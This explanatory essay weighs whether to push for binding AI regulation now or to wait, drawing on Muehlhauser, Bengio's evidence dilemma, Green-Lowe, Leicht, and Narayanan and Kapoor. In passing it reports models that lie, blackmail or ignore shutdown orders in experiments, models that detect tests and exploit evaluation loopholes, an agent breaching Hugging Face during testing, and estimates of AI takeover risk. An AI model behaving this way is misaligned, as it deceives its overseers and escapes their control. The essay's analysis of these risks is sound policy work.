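# AI governance under strategic uncertainty: whether to act now or wait, and how to choose measures unlikely to backfire

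## Why it is hard to know which AI policies help

AI governance is the set of norms, laws, policies and institutions that shape how artificial intelligence affects society, and the work of improving them. It includes the rules companies set for their own systems as well as what governments do. One branch of the field focuses on the most capable AI and the largest harms, such as AI helping someone build a biological weapon or AI systems permanently escaping human control. People in that branch mostly want governments to reduce these dangers, but they disagree about whether anyone knows enough yet to press for binding rules. Binding rules here are legal duties that restrict how companies develop or release AI, not duties only to disclose information.

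### From a research paper to a lower risk

Researchers in AI governance study how AI may develop and which rules might work. Advocates take proposals to legislators and company boards, lawyers and technical specialists draft the text, and funders build institutions and train people to staff them. Hardly any of this work lowers risk directly. For a research paper to help, for example, it has to persuade an official, the official has to get a rule adopted, the rule has to change what a developer does, and that change has to make a disaster less likely.

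The chain has worked for other technologies. *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, written in 2020 by Luke Muehlhauser, then head of AI governance at the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy, opens with the example of the Soviet Union, which held more than 27,000 nuclear weapons as it collapsed in 1991. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on proliferation, whose members briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar on a report about who would control the arsenal. Later that year the senators introduced a bill to fund the dismantling of the weapons, which a co-author of the report helped draft. By 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads and 926 intercontinental missiles.

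Muehlhauser offered the story only as proof that governance can matter on this scale, but it also shows what AI policy lacks. In the nuclear case, the last step from policy to lower risk was short, because destroying a warhead removes the risk that someone will steal it. Few AI policies are tied so closely to lower risk. Most aim at an "intermediate goal", the field's term for something governance work can pursue directly, such as a law that makes companies report accidents, in the expectation that it will lower risk later. Strategic clarity means knowing which of these goals would improve the outcome of advanced AI, and by roughly how much.

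### A funder's doubts, and a list of policies

In 2020 Open Philanthropy had no concrete list of intermediate goals for AI governance. One difficulty in choosing such goals is sign uncertainty, which means not knowing whether a measure would help or harm on balance, as opposed to how much it would help. For example, tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or might increase it by favouring AI development in countries with lower safety standards and less interest in cooperation. Faster AI progress might make economies grow and so make politics less zero-sum, or it might leave too little time to find technical and legal solutions.

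An example in the same post shows why a risk of harm matters to a funder. Suppose a grant of $1 million has a 60% chance of achieving nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, so each unit costs $25,000. Now suppose the chance of benefit is still 40%, but there is a 40% chance of achieving nothing and a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm. The grant is still twice as likely to do good as harm, but its expected value halves to (0.4 × 100) − (0.2 × 100) = 20 units, at a cost of $50,000 each. Muehlhauser wrote that he met this problem more often in governance grants than in grants for technical research on alignment, which means making AI systems reliably do what their designers intend. Much of the governance money therefore went to research and training.

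A year later, Muehlhauser (2021) set out the diagnosis more fully in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*. The piece, written for longtermists (people who give great moral weight to the far future), named three bottlenecks. Only a few thousand people shared that outlook, and far fewer had the skills for AI governance. Funders also lacked the strategic clarity to know which intermediate goals were good value "or even net-positive". Clear goals would have eased the shortage of people, because funders could then pay any competent person to pursue them, whatever that person's motives. But the research that might clarify those goals was hard to hand to outsiders, who would approach a question differently if they had other outcomes in mind.

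His evidence came from hundreds of hours of discussing possible goals with veterans of the field. He found very little agreement, even on whether slower AI progress would make catastrophe less likely, or whether anyone could align a broadly superhuman system built with familiar methods. He thought there might be less agreement than a few years before, possibly because more people had joined the debate. These are his impressions of private conversations, and some of the experts could be right even though they disagree. Still, he was well placed to judge, and he had a strong incentive to find agreement because his programme was struggling to spend its money as fast as it wanted to.

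In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, Muehlhauser (2023) recalled his earlier doubt, said that much had changed, and listed twelve measures that he guessed would reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin.

- Three concern hardware: security features on advanced chips, a register of those chips with licences for large clusters of them, and a means of shutting clusters down quickly.
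- Six concern the developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their day: export controls on the models, a licence to develop them, information security, testing with an independent auditor, incident reporting, and clearer liability for harm.
- Three would support safety work: public money for chosen kinds of alignment research, public money for defensive security research, and an antitrust exemption so that rival companies can cooperate on safety.

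He gave a general reason for wanting regulation and very little argument for the particular items. He believes that the United States generally over-regulates. But half the experts who answered a survey had seen a reasonable chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI, possibly extinction, and he thought that warranted ambitious rules. After the recent advances in AI, many people were also asking him what governments should do. None of the ideas, he warned, had received enough scrutiny, and many things could make them net-negative even if his picture of the situation was right. (He disclosed that he sat on the board of Anthropic, an AI developer, without pay or shares.)

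Between 2021 and 2023 he became more willing to name policies despite low confidence in them, but a footnote shows that his doubt remained. His job was to answer such questions, yet his view of subsidies for American chip factories and AI research reversed within a year. He had weakly favoured them, but by 2023 he weakly expected them to do net harm, because they would probably hasten transformative AI (AI with an impact at least as great as that of the Industrial Revolution). He added that more analysis could change his mind back.

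His employer, since renamed Coefficient Giving, took a similarly mixed view. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen write that governments can and should use many policy levers right now, but also that experts disagree substantially about how such levers would affect risks and benefits. Both statements can be true if some measures are safe enough to pursue while others remain a gamble, but it is hard to tell which are which.

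### Three kinds of uncertainty

The doubt has several parts, and different discoveries would settle each of them.

Some of the uncertainty is about the technology. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that progress between now and 2030 will slow, continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. Nobody knows how hard alignment will be, either. A rule that delays new models would add little safety and postpone their benefits if alignment is easy, but it could be very valuable if alignment is hard.

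It is also hard to predict how companies and states will react to a policy. Developers have commercial reasons to keep information to themselves, so outsiders often cannot tell how a company would respond to a rule. Bengio (2025) noted in the first full *International AI Safety Report* that competition may also lead both companies and governments to neglect risk management. A rival government might copy an American rule or use it to catch up. In a 2020 post, Muehlhauser raised the possibility that regulation would favour less careful countries, but in a 2023 post he guessed that the United States could move first and then persuade others to follow, as he thought had happened with its October 2022 export controls on chips.

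Even someone who understood the technology and the actors could misjudge what a policy would do. For example, a law requiring safety tests might produce certificates that reassure people but provide little evidence that a model is safe. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Poor drafting can also make a policy backfire. Muehlhauser warned that if a law defines alignment research too loosely, public funding for it can widen the gap between what AI can do and what anyone can control.

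People can reach opposite conclusions about a policy because they disagree about one uncertain fact. Suppose a law requires a licence to train the most powerful models in the United States. If foreign rivals are far behind, or adopt the same rule, the law lets the government see dangerous projects and stop them. If rivals are close behind and careless, the law may let them take the lead. Suppose, for illustration, that the law lowers the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points in the first case and raises it by 3 points in the second. If p is the probability of the second case, the law reduces the overall risk only if 2(1 − p) is greater than 3p, which means that p must be below 40%. Someone who puts p at 30% should support the law and someone who puts it at 50% should oppose it, even if they agree about everything else, including how dangerous AI is.

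### The evidence dilemma

These difficulties give governments a timing problem, which Bengio calls the "evidence dilemma". AI systems can gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks takes time to collect and assess. If a government acts on thin evidence, its measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared or even unable to mitigate the risk. In an example from the 2025 edition, academic cheating with AI went from negligible to widespread within a year. A university that waited for solid data before changing its exams would have got that data after the cheating had spread. The faster a risk emerges, the less a government can rely on reacting to it and the more valuable preparation becomes.

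The 2026 edition describes the risk of early action in stronger terms. The key findings of 2025 said that measures might be "ineffective or unnecessary". The 2026 introduction says "ineffective or even harmful", and the executive summary adds that ineffective measures can become entrenched. If the worst result of acting early is wasted effort, a large enough danger justifies acting on weak evidence, much as people insure a house that will probably never burn. But if an early measure could itself do damage, the size of the danger is not enough to justify it, because a bad rule could make that danger worse.

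Some arrangements ease the dilemma. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to apply particular safeguards if tests show that a model has a particular ability. Other arrangements require the developer to provide evidence that a model is safe before releasing it. Such triggers can work before a danger is proven. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. But triggers depend on accurate tests, and most of these arrangements are voluntary. Twelve companies published or updated plans for managing such risks in 2025, and Bengio and colleagues call the effectiveness of these plans uncertain.

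Waiting also produces more evidence about the technology than about policy. Observers learn something about AI from each new model, whether or not a legislature acts, but they learn much less about the effects of a licensing law if nobody has passed one. Neither edition recommends a policy, and the dilemma alone does not favour acting or waiting.

### Terms for choosing under uncertainty

Three more terms recur in the argument over what to do.

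A low-regret measure is nearly as good as the best available choice in every future one takes seriously, though it need not be the best in any of them. Incident reporting is a plausible candidate because it may be a fairly small burden if AI turns out to be safe, and it gives warning if AI does not. Whether a measure qualifies depends on which futures one takes seriously, and calculating the regret can give a different answer from first impressions.

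Option value is the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known, and economists have formal models of it. It can be a reason to act as well as a reason to wait, though people often cite it for waiting. A government that has no register of chips and no way to shut down a computing cluster will have fewer choices later. Muehlhauser argued in 2023 that creating the ability to slow AI during the most dangerous period matters more than slowing it now, and he thought most of his twelve measures would help with that.

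Political capital is the goodwill, credibility and influence that advocates or politicians can use to get a measure adopted. In a 2021 essay, Muehlhauser advised readers who lacked strategic clarity to consider spending years earning credibility in government or industry, and then using it during an "AI crunch time", when people might make the most important decisions. He guessed that if this period came this century, it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last two to fifteen years. His advice assumes that political capital will keep its value until then, and that the people who hold it will recognise when the period has begun.

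People who accept most of this draw three different conclusions from it. Some think good policies are already available and delay is the main danger, so advocates should push for regulation now. Others think early rules tend to go wrong and use up goodwill that advocates will need later, so governments should wait to impose binding rules until they know more. A third group wants governments to start by building the staff, information, legal powers and technical skill they need to regulate competently, and to hold off on binding rules in the meantime.

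## The case for pushing for regulation now

Jason Green-Lowe argued in detail for regulating soon in a series of posts in 2025. He ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy group that asked Congress for a licensing system for advanced AI, with independent audits, stronger liability and emergency powers. He had a stake in the argument, since the series opened with an appeal for donations to CAIP. The group has since run out of money and closed.

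### Why some regulation might beat none

Green-Lowe argues first that a company that releases a risky model early keeps most of the gains, such as profit and market share, while people everywhere bear the losses if the model helps someone build a weapon or escapes human control. The courts do little to correct this. A bystander harmed by an AI product may get nothing, because most victims never sue and most lawsuits end in dismissal or a small settlement. Carmakers similarly had too little reason to fit seat belts voluntarily, even though society as a whole was better off with them.

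His remedy would require a chief executive to check with at least one other person who has reason to object before deploying a model that cost a billion dollars. That person could be an insurer, an auditor, a regulator, a safety researcher with legal protection for whistleblowing, or an in-house lawyer who fears an expensive lawsuit. Bad release decisions are high-stakes and often foreseeable, so he thinks a check that catches only some of them is clearly better than no check.

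He also doesn't think anyone needs to know whether superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything) will arrive in 2027, 2037 or 2047. Experiments have already shown models that at least occasionally lie, blackmail people or ignore orders to shut down, and experts have repeatedly underestimated what the next models would be able to do. He argues that if AI systems may put their own power first and could plausibly outcompete people, the correct level of regulation today "is not zero". In reply to Muehlhauser's doubts, he says that radical uncertainty suits only the very beginning of a field, and that by 2025 a tentative stance on most AI governance policies was no longer appropriate. He thinks anyone who is still unsure should name a specific downside that might outweigh the benefits.

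That last demand is fair, because it gives people something specific to check instead of a general unease. But most of Green-Lowe's evidence is about the danger, not the remedy. He compares AI policy with conservation, where nobody serious now doubts that public wetlands help protect biodiversity. Conservationists have seen wetlands work, whereas AI researchers have seen models misbehave but have hardly any experience of an audit requirement preventing a disaster. Some regulation may well be better than none, but a particular bill could still do more harm than good.

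Requiring AI companies to get a second opinion looks like one of the safer measures, but the timing matters. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach began during an internal test of an unreleased model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), so a check just before deployment would have come too late.

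Green-Lowe also wrote that AI executives do not want regulation, at least not the kind that would effectively promote safety. This now needs some qualification, because a developer may want regulation but also want to choose its form. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft that Anthropic shared with members of Congress. Registered outside evaluators would regularly review the largest developers and report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The draft is also fairly lenient toward Anthropic, since only the Commerce Department could seek to block a model, by asking a federal judge, and the law would override some state rules.

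### What the cost arithmetic leaves out

CAIP's estimate for a strict regime was about $60 million a year in public spending and $1 billion a year in compliance costs for the whole industry. Green-Lowe sets this against a small chance of preventing an enormous disaster. He values a life at $1 million, which he calls conservative, and supposes that regulation gives a 0.1% chance of averting a billion deaths:

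0.001 × 1,000,000,000 lives × $1,000,000 = $1 trillion

The benefit is more than 900 times the annual cost of $1.06 billion. He does not derive the 0.1%, but the conclusion holds even at a much lower figure. One year of the regime would pay for itself if it had about a one-in-a-million chance of averting the disaster, and ten years would need a chance of about one in 100,000. If regulation can only help or do nothing, it is very hard to argue that it costs too much.

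But the law may also do harm. Suppose it either lowers or raises the chance of the disaster by 0.1 percentage points. If it is 60% likely to help, its expected value is (0.6 − 0.4) × $1 trillion, or $200 billion, before costs. If it is only 40% likely to help, the expected loss is $200 billion before costs. At exactly 50%, the expected benefit and harm cancel out, leaving only the $1.06 billion cost of compliance. That cost is small compared with $200 billion, so the result depends almost entirely on whether the law is more likely to help or to harm, and the calculation assumes that it helps.

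This does not defeat Green-Lowe's case. If the possible benefit and harm are about equal in size, a supporter needs only slightly better than even odds of benefit, not certainty. Elsewhere in the series, he also answers several specific fears of backfire, where a measure or the campaign for it leaves risk higher than doing nothing would have. But his confidence in the law comes from those answers, so the law's low price adds little to his case.

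### How long a rule takes

The more practical part of his argument concerns lead time, the gap between deciding to seek a rule and the rule changing what developers do. He imagines a bill introduced in May 2025 with passionate support from both parties. Congress would need at least six to nine months to pass it. The responsible agency would then need several months to hire staff and several more to draft regulations, and companies would get a few months to comply. On this optimistic schedule, the rules would be in effect by about October 2027.

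No bill had that kind of support in 2025. Green-Lowe guessed that several well-funded advocacy groups might need three years to build an effective mass movement, which moves the date to 2030. He thought that could easily be too late, even if superintelligence had not arrived by then. Governments need to act while AI companies are still small enough to be subordinate to them, and a company would be harder to regulate once the armed forces depended on its software.

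Congress had not passed any of the leading bills on frontier AI by late November 2026.

- The FRONTIER Act would make developers publish plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent verification. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. In September, Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. At the start of December, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relayed a report that Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without him.
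- The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a system. It was still in committee on 26 November, as Broadband Breakfast reported.
- The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, release would generally depend on the developer following the agency's recommendations.

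President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI security in June 2026. It directs agencies to set up a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government early access to their models. According to MeriTalk, the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

Green-Lowe's faster schedule assumed massive support from the first day, so this record does not refute it. The slower one looks more realistic. If the new Congress starts work in January 2027 and passes a law in six to nine months, and implementation then takes the 20 or so months his schedule allows, the rules would begin to work between March and June 2029. It may take longer, because Democrats won both chambers in the November elections but face a Republican president. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says divided government makes the scope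 and timing of any law uncertain.

Some of the delay depends on how a law is drafted. The AI Kill Switch Act would require rules within 90 days of enactment, far sooner than Green-Lowe's schedule, although an agency might miss the deadline. Legislators can also include something close to his second opinion in a bill with sponsors from both parties. The discussion draft behind the FRONTIER Act would have required outside audits every six months and protected whistleblowers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). But the draft would also have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI, so advocates of audits would have had to decide whether to accept that trade-off.

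The long lead time for legislation is a strong reason to begin the political work early, but a weaker reason to support whichever bill is available, because advocates can spend the years before a vote working out what a bill should contain. If superintelligence arrives in 2027 or 2028, as in the shortest forecasts, a new federal law would probably come too late to matter much. People who expect this have more reason to look for something faster than an act of Congress.

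### Research or advocacy

Green-Lowe thinks the AI governance field has its ratio of researchers to advocates backwards. He counted 202.5 full-time-equivalent researchers and 55.75 advocates in the United States, or about 3.6 researchers per advocate. In his view, the basic problem is that developers have bad incentives. Everyone involved already understands this reasonably well, and changing the incentives takes political effort. He expresses the value of the movement's work as Q × P, where Q is the quality of its ideas and P is the power of its advocacy, so better ideas achieve almost nothing if P is close to zero.

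Green-Lowe also estimated how little time a congressional staff member can give each proposal. Someone who works 3,000 hours a year and covers six policy areas would have 500 hours for each area. If each area has 20 topics, and each topic has 25 proposals, that leaves 25 hours per topic and one hour per proposal, which interruptions reduce to perhaps 20 or 30 minutes. A staff member who has never studied AI is unlikely to absorb a technical paper in that time. He concludes that even an excellent idea needs someone who will go to the Capitol repeatedly and explain it in person.

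If a policy does more harm than good, Q is negative and more powerful advocacy makes the result worse. Research can raise Q or show that it is below zero. The ratio of researchers to advocates is not enough to determine whether the field has too many of either, because that depends on how many of its existing ideas are good enough to promote.

The head of CeSIA, a French think tank that works on AI safety, took Green-Lowe's side in a 2026 essay. He argued that the bottleneck is political will, not research. He disclosed that his organisation does this kind of advocacy and told readers to discount his view accordingly. He would like American AI governance to have as many advocates as researchers, or perhaps even three times as many.

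Most of his evidence concerns how rarely policymakers hear about the largest risks. His team searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI. Fewer than 1% discussed AI as an existential danger, though about 7% raised concerns about losing control of it. Forty members of the US Congress, also about 7%, had publicly discussed loss of control or AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most tasks). Senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, 84 with industry and 12 with civil society. From his own experience, he thinks a large majority of the people who organise AI summits or staff the Commission have never discussed these dangers.

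These figures show that the subject seldom comes up, but people may still have heard of it. The essay reports a competing explanation from Dean Ball, an American policy writer, who found at a summit in Delhi that many officials had heard of AGI and dismissed it, partly because they saw it as an American imperialist idea. In that case, more meetings might change little. The head of CeSIA replies that the messengers should be independent of American companies. The trend in Congress is more encouraging for him, since the number of members who discuss these risks has doubled roughly every five and a half months since early 2023. Some of that growth is probably due to events and better AI systems rather than advocacy.

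He also points out that companies do not use the safety practices they already know. In a 2024 assessment by SaferAI, an organisation that rates developers' risk management, the best company scored 35%. A company that adopted all the best practices found across the industry would have scored 59%. That gap supports him, since closing it requires pressure but no new ideas. But such a company would still be 41 points short of 100%, and pressure alone cannot produce methods that nobody has developed. He told a reader who doubted that current practices were sufficient that people would find out by using them. That is a good argument for measures such as incident reporting, which produce evidence as they operate.

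### How much political will might be worth

The essay illustrates the stakes with estimates by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. His scenarios differ in how hard the world tries to reduce the risk. In Plan D, which is roughly the present situation, perhaps ten people inside each company are trying to put safety measures in place. In Plan A, governments reach a strong international agreement, enforce it and slow AI down. Plans B and C lie in between. He tentatively put the chance that AI systems take over at about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A. Part of the reduction comes directly from greater seriousness, and part from having time to apply technical safety work.

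The figures are one expert's judgement. Greenblatt has a good forecasting record, having come second among 413 entries in a contest to predict AI developments in 2025 (Mowshowitz 2026, *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*). But skill at predicting AI progress may not carry over to estimating what would happen under a treaty that does not exist, and nobody can check such an estimate against results, as the contest could with its forecasts after a year.

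Greenblatt also now expects a significantly smaller reduction. In a reply to the essay, he wrote that it would depend heavily on how well governments carried out the plan and on how robust and focused the political will was. His newer figures are about 45% for Plan D and 19% for Plan A, a reduction of 58%, which would still be very large. He defined the plans somewhat differently the second time, so the 7% and the 19% are not strictly comparable.

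It is far from clear that Plan A could happen. Greenblatt helped write the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction. The plan needs an agreement between the two countries by 2029. Mowshowitz collects several objections, including the worry that China would accept equality with the United States in AI but not a permanent second place, while the United States would insist on staying ahead. If so, there may be no deal that both would sign. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who helped critique drafts of the scenario, complained that readers cannot easily tell which parts are goals and which are there for realism. A commenter under the post, apparently someone who helped write the plan, estimated a chance of around 50% that the agreement would dissolve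 or seriously degrade before 2040.

Even if Greenblatt's numbers are right, they compare whole futures, and an advocate can only make one future slightly more likely than another. If a campaign raised the chance of Plan A from 5% to 6%, and the world would otherwise follow Plan D, overall risk would fall by 0.26 percentage points on the newer figures. That would be an extraordinary result for a campaign, but the 1-point rise is hypothetical, and neither Greenblatt nor the essay offers evidence for any particular increase. Audits or whistleblower protection would not amount to Plan A either. They might make later cooperation easier, but the large reduction in risk depends on the international agreement.

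### Knowing what to ask for

Ngo has also argued that raising awareness can backfire if advocates have no concrete proposals. People who become convinced that AI is powerful may join the race to build it, and some may found new laboratories, as the founders of OpenAI did. The head of CeSIA partly agrees, but replies that the main failure is raising awareness without requesting anything, and that advocates now have plenty to request, including enforcement of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers.

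Advocates can have specific requests without knowing which of them would help. He urges them to unite behind a common demand, as hundreds of organisations did in the campaign to ban nuclear weapons, and suggests that the specific demand might matter less than the agreement. This is sensible if all the candidate demands would reduce risk, but not if some would increase it. The proposals before Congress also rest on different views of the danger. One would let a security agency hold up a release, while Anthropic's draft would forbid every agency except the Commerce Department from trying to do so. Someone who mainly fears reckless companies and someone who mainly fears government abuse of AI could both want regulation now and still oppose each other's bill.

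A bill can also fail to cover the problem that drew attention to it. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill covers systems that a company offers to third parties and counts only incidents that happen outside structured testing. The breach involved an unreleased model and began inside a test, so it would apparently not have counted. Legislators can correct such definitions before they vote, but only if someone first checks the text against what happened.

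## The case for holding back binding rules until more is known

Critics of early regulation argue that legislators who write rules for a young technology have to guess what it will become, and often guess wrong. A bill that leaves out the incident people are worried about is a small example. Some critics also worry that advocates may lose trust if they demand rules against a danger that has not yet appeared. Better drafting could reduce the number of badly aimed rules but would do little to restore lost trust.

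### Rules that miss their target

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, its course is easy to change, but nobody knows what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, companies and users have built so much around it that changing course is slow and expensive. The dilemma overlaps with Bengio's evidence dilemma, but it puts more weight on how control gets harder over time.

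That rising cost may be a reason to act early, but people who would rather wait reply that rules become entrenched too. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that governments have been terrible at predicting technology and that regulatory regimes are harder to change than people expect. If so, a mistaken early rule may still be in force when the government knows enough to write a good one.

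Those who favor waiting cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 as one example. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article on how legal rules come to miss their purpose, describes it in detail. Congress wanted to settle a long dispute over home taping, so the act let people copy music freely but added a royalty to the price of digital recording equipment. Legislators assumed that digital audio tape recorders would soon be in every home and wrote elaborate rules for them, but their definition of a digital musical recording left out anything on a computer hard drive.

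The tape recorders never caught on. The record industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, and lost because the Rio took its files only from a hard drive. The court noted that its decision would "effectively eviscerate the Act", which was then less than seven years old.

Acting early may not have been the main mistake. *Everything You Want* (Bambauer, 2024) treats the same law as a case of legislative capture, in which an interest group obtains rules made to suit its own industry. A later Congress under the same pressure might have written an equally bad law. The damage was also fairly modest, since the act mostly became irrelevant.

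American export controls on computers in the 1990s did more harm. The government wanted to keep powerful machines away from countries that might use them to design missiles or nuclear weapons. In 1991 it defined a supercomputer as one that could exceed 195 million theoretical operations per second. Computers made abroad soon passed that speed, so the Clinton administration raised the limit in six steps, to 85,000 million in 2000, about 436 times the original figure. By then buyers could link cheap computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, but the government kept this type of limit until 2006. The controls cost American companies foreign sales, and for nearly seven years they had little to do with national security.

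Rules for AI often rely on a numerical threshold, such as a set amount of computing used to train a model. Computing gets cheaper, and better algorithms need less of it. Between 2017 and 2021, the cost of training a simple system to classify images with 93% accuracy fell from $1,000 to $5. A fixed threshold therefore tends to cover models that have become ordinary and miss capable ones that needed less computing.

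Winter and Bullock think this would have happened to SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a state-of-the-art reasoning model. DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the underlying base model. Winter and Bullock conclude that DeepSeek would have made the threshold "more or less obsolete" within months, and changing it would have required a new bill.

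That conclusion is too strong. The $6 million covers only the final training run and leaves out earlier experiments, staff and the further training that turned the base model into R1. The bill would still have applied to the most expensive models, which are often the first to gain new abilities. But DeepSeek did show that a developer could get close to the frontier for much less than legislators had expected, so a law limited to the most expensive models could have missed a dangerous one.

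Legislators could avoid some of this by letting an agency set the number. Earlier versions of SB 1047 did so, and Winter and Bullock think the fixed cost figure probably went in to reassure startups. Agencies can move quickly. After the United States restricted chip exports to China in October 2022, Nvidia sold modified chips that complied with the limits. The Commerce Department announced a rule against those chips a year later, and it took effect in less than a week. But this flexibility gives officials more power and companies less certainty.

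An agency cannot easily repair a law based on wrong assumptions about the technology. According to *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025), policymakers spent a decade designing regulatory tools around predictive AI, such as systems that score applicants for loans or jobs. Many of the features those tools rely on matter less for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The European Union's AI Act has a related problem. It regulates models rather than the companies that make them, so it is often unclear whether a developer who modifies a model has created a new one with its own legal duties.

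Mistakes of this kind are a good reason to be wary of detailed early rules, but waiting does not reliably prevent them. Congress adopted the main wording of the current Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1996, long after computers came into use. Read literally, the law makes it a crime to break a website's terms of service, and prosecutors charged several people on that basis before courts narrowed it. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* gives examples of early rules that failed badly, but it does not compare them in detail with rules for older technologies, so it does not show how much more often early rules fail than late ones.

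### What an early campaign costs

The political argument applies even to a well-drafted rule. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, accepts that the evidence for the risks of advanced AI is strong, but doubts that advocates should already have been seeking rules for systems that did not exist, such as models that could help with large cyberattacks or escape human control.

Part of his reasoning is that a new rule immediately burdens companies with reporting duties and paperwork, and the public sees yet another regulation. The benefit is preventing a future disaster, so nobody's life gets noticeably better in the near term. This makes the rule unpopular and easy to organise against.

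Leicht also expects what he calls a "boy-who-cried-wolf" effect. Advocates of restrictive rules have to describe the danger vividly. They usually add that any single risk may be unlikely, but officials in short meetings remember only the frightening scenario. He says this happened with AI and biological weapons, where some officials came away thinking the danger was more urgent than the evidence justified. When studies then suggested that current models gave limited help, the advocates who had relied on that example lost credibility.

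Even a forecaster whose probabilities are accurate would have the same problem. Suppose an advocate warns of five dangers and gives each a 20% chance of appearing within two years. If the estimates are right, an average of four of the five dangers will not appear in that time. If the dangers are also independent, there is about a one-in-three chance (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) that none will. An official who remembers the warnings but not the probabilities may then stop listening to the advocate, even though the estimates were accurate.

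Leicht relies on his own observation of policy circles and does not measure how much trust advocates lost. His biological example has also looked different since 2025, when several developers could not rule out that kind of help and added safeguards, so the people who raised the alarm were partly right, though early. But this also supports Leicht's concern, because officials who had stopped listening would have been slower to notice the change.

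He thinks the early push left behind an organised opposition and did not clearly raise the chance of comprehensive safety laws by, say, 2028, though nobody can check what would have happened otherwise. He would rather advocates had built government institutions. He criticises only those who expected another chance, and thinks advocates who believed this was their only one should, if anything, have pushed harder.

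Leicht has since applied similar reasoning to newer proposals. In July 2025 he wrote a post on why governments might not be quite ready to regulate AI comprehensively, and in March 2026 he called pausing AI "bad policy and worse politics".

### Doubts that AI needs special rules

Leicht wants advocates to choose a better moment, but Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer on technology, doubts that AI needs much new law. He favours "permissionless innovation", which lets developers try things without asking first. Under this approach, as Winter and Bullock describe it, the government would enforce existing laws and help industry regulate itself through tools such as voluntary standards.

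Winter and Bullock acknowledge that the history of nuclear power lends this view some support. Heavy regulation arguably made nuclear plants too expensive to compete, and air pollution from other fuels has probably caused hundreds of thousands of early deaths. But hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons. Winter and Bullock conclude that a hands-off policy usually depends on a belief, often unstated, that AI will not become nearly that dangerous. People who hold that belief can reasonably agree with Thierer, but others would need a separate argument for a hands-off policy.

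Dean Ball's objection was narrower. In *What Comes After SB 1047?*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he called the vetoed bill too sweeping. It covered liability, customer checks at data centres, audits, a new regulator, whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, but only liability got much public debate. He also opposed rules for every use of AI, because businesses were still discovering what it was good for and lawmakers tend to define important uses too broadly. The American definition of "critical infrastructure", for instance, includes casinos and ballparks. But he thought sensible separate measures on audits, whistleblower protection or transparency were possible.

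Ball later advised the Trump White House. In May 2026 he and Ben Buchanan, a former adviser to President Biden, wrote in the *New York Times* that AI posed immediate risks to national security and that Washington lacked urgency (Ball and Buchanan, 2026, *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren't Doing Nearly Enough*). According to AI Law Wiki (2026), they called for mandatory safety audits of frontier models and tighter controls on chip exports. In 2024 Ball had been open to audits and invited discussion of them, but he now wanted the government to require them.

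Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, start from a different forecast. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect people to remain in control of AI as it spreads, much as with earlier technologies. They call catastrophic misalignment (an AI system pursuing the wrong goals with disastrous results) a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could help settle whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth before further measurements resolved the doubt.

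Narayanan and Kapoor also reject using probabilities to decide such questions. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and poker players can calculate odds from the rules of the game. AI forecasters have no comparable record or rules, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a government cannot decide on a licensing law by asking whether the chance of careless rivals overtaking it is above or below 40%, because nobody has a sound basis for either answer.

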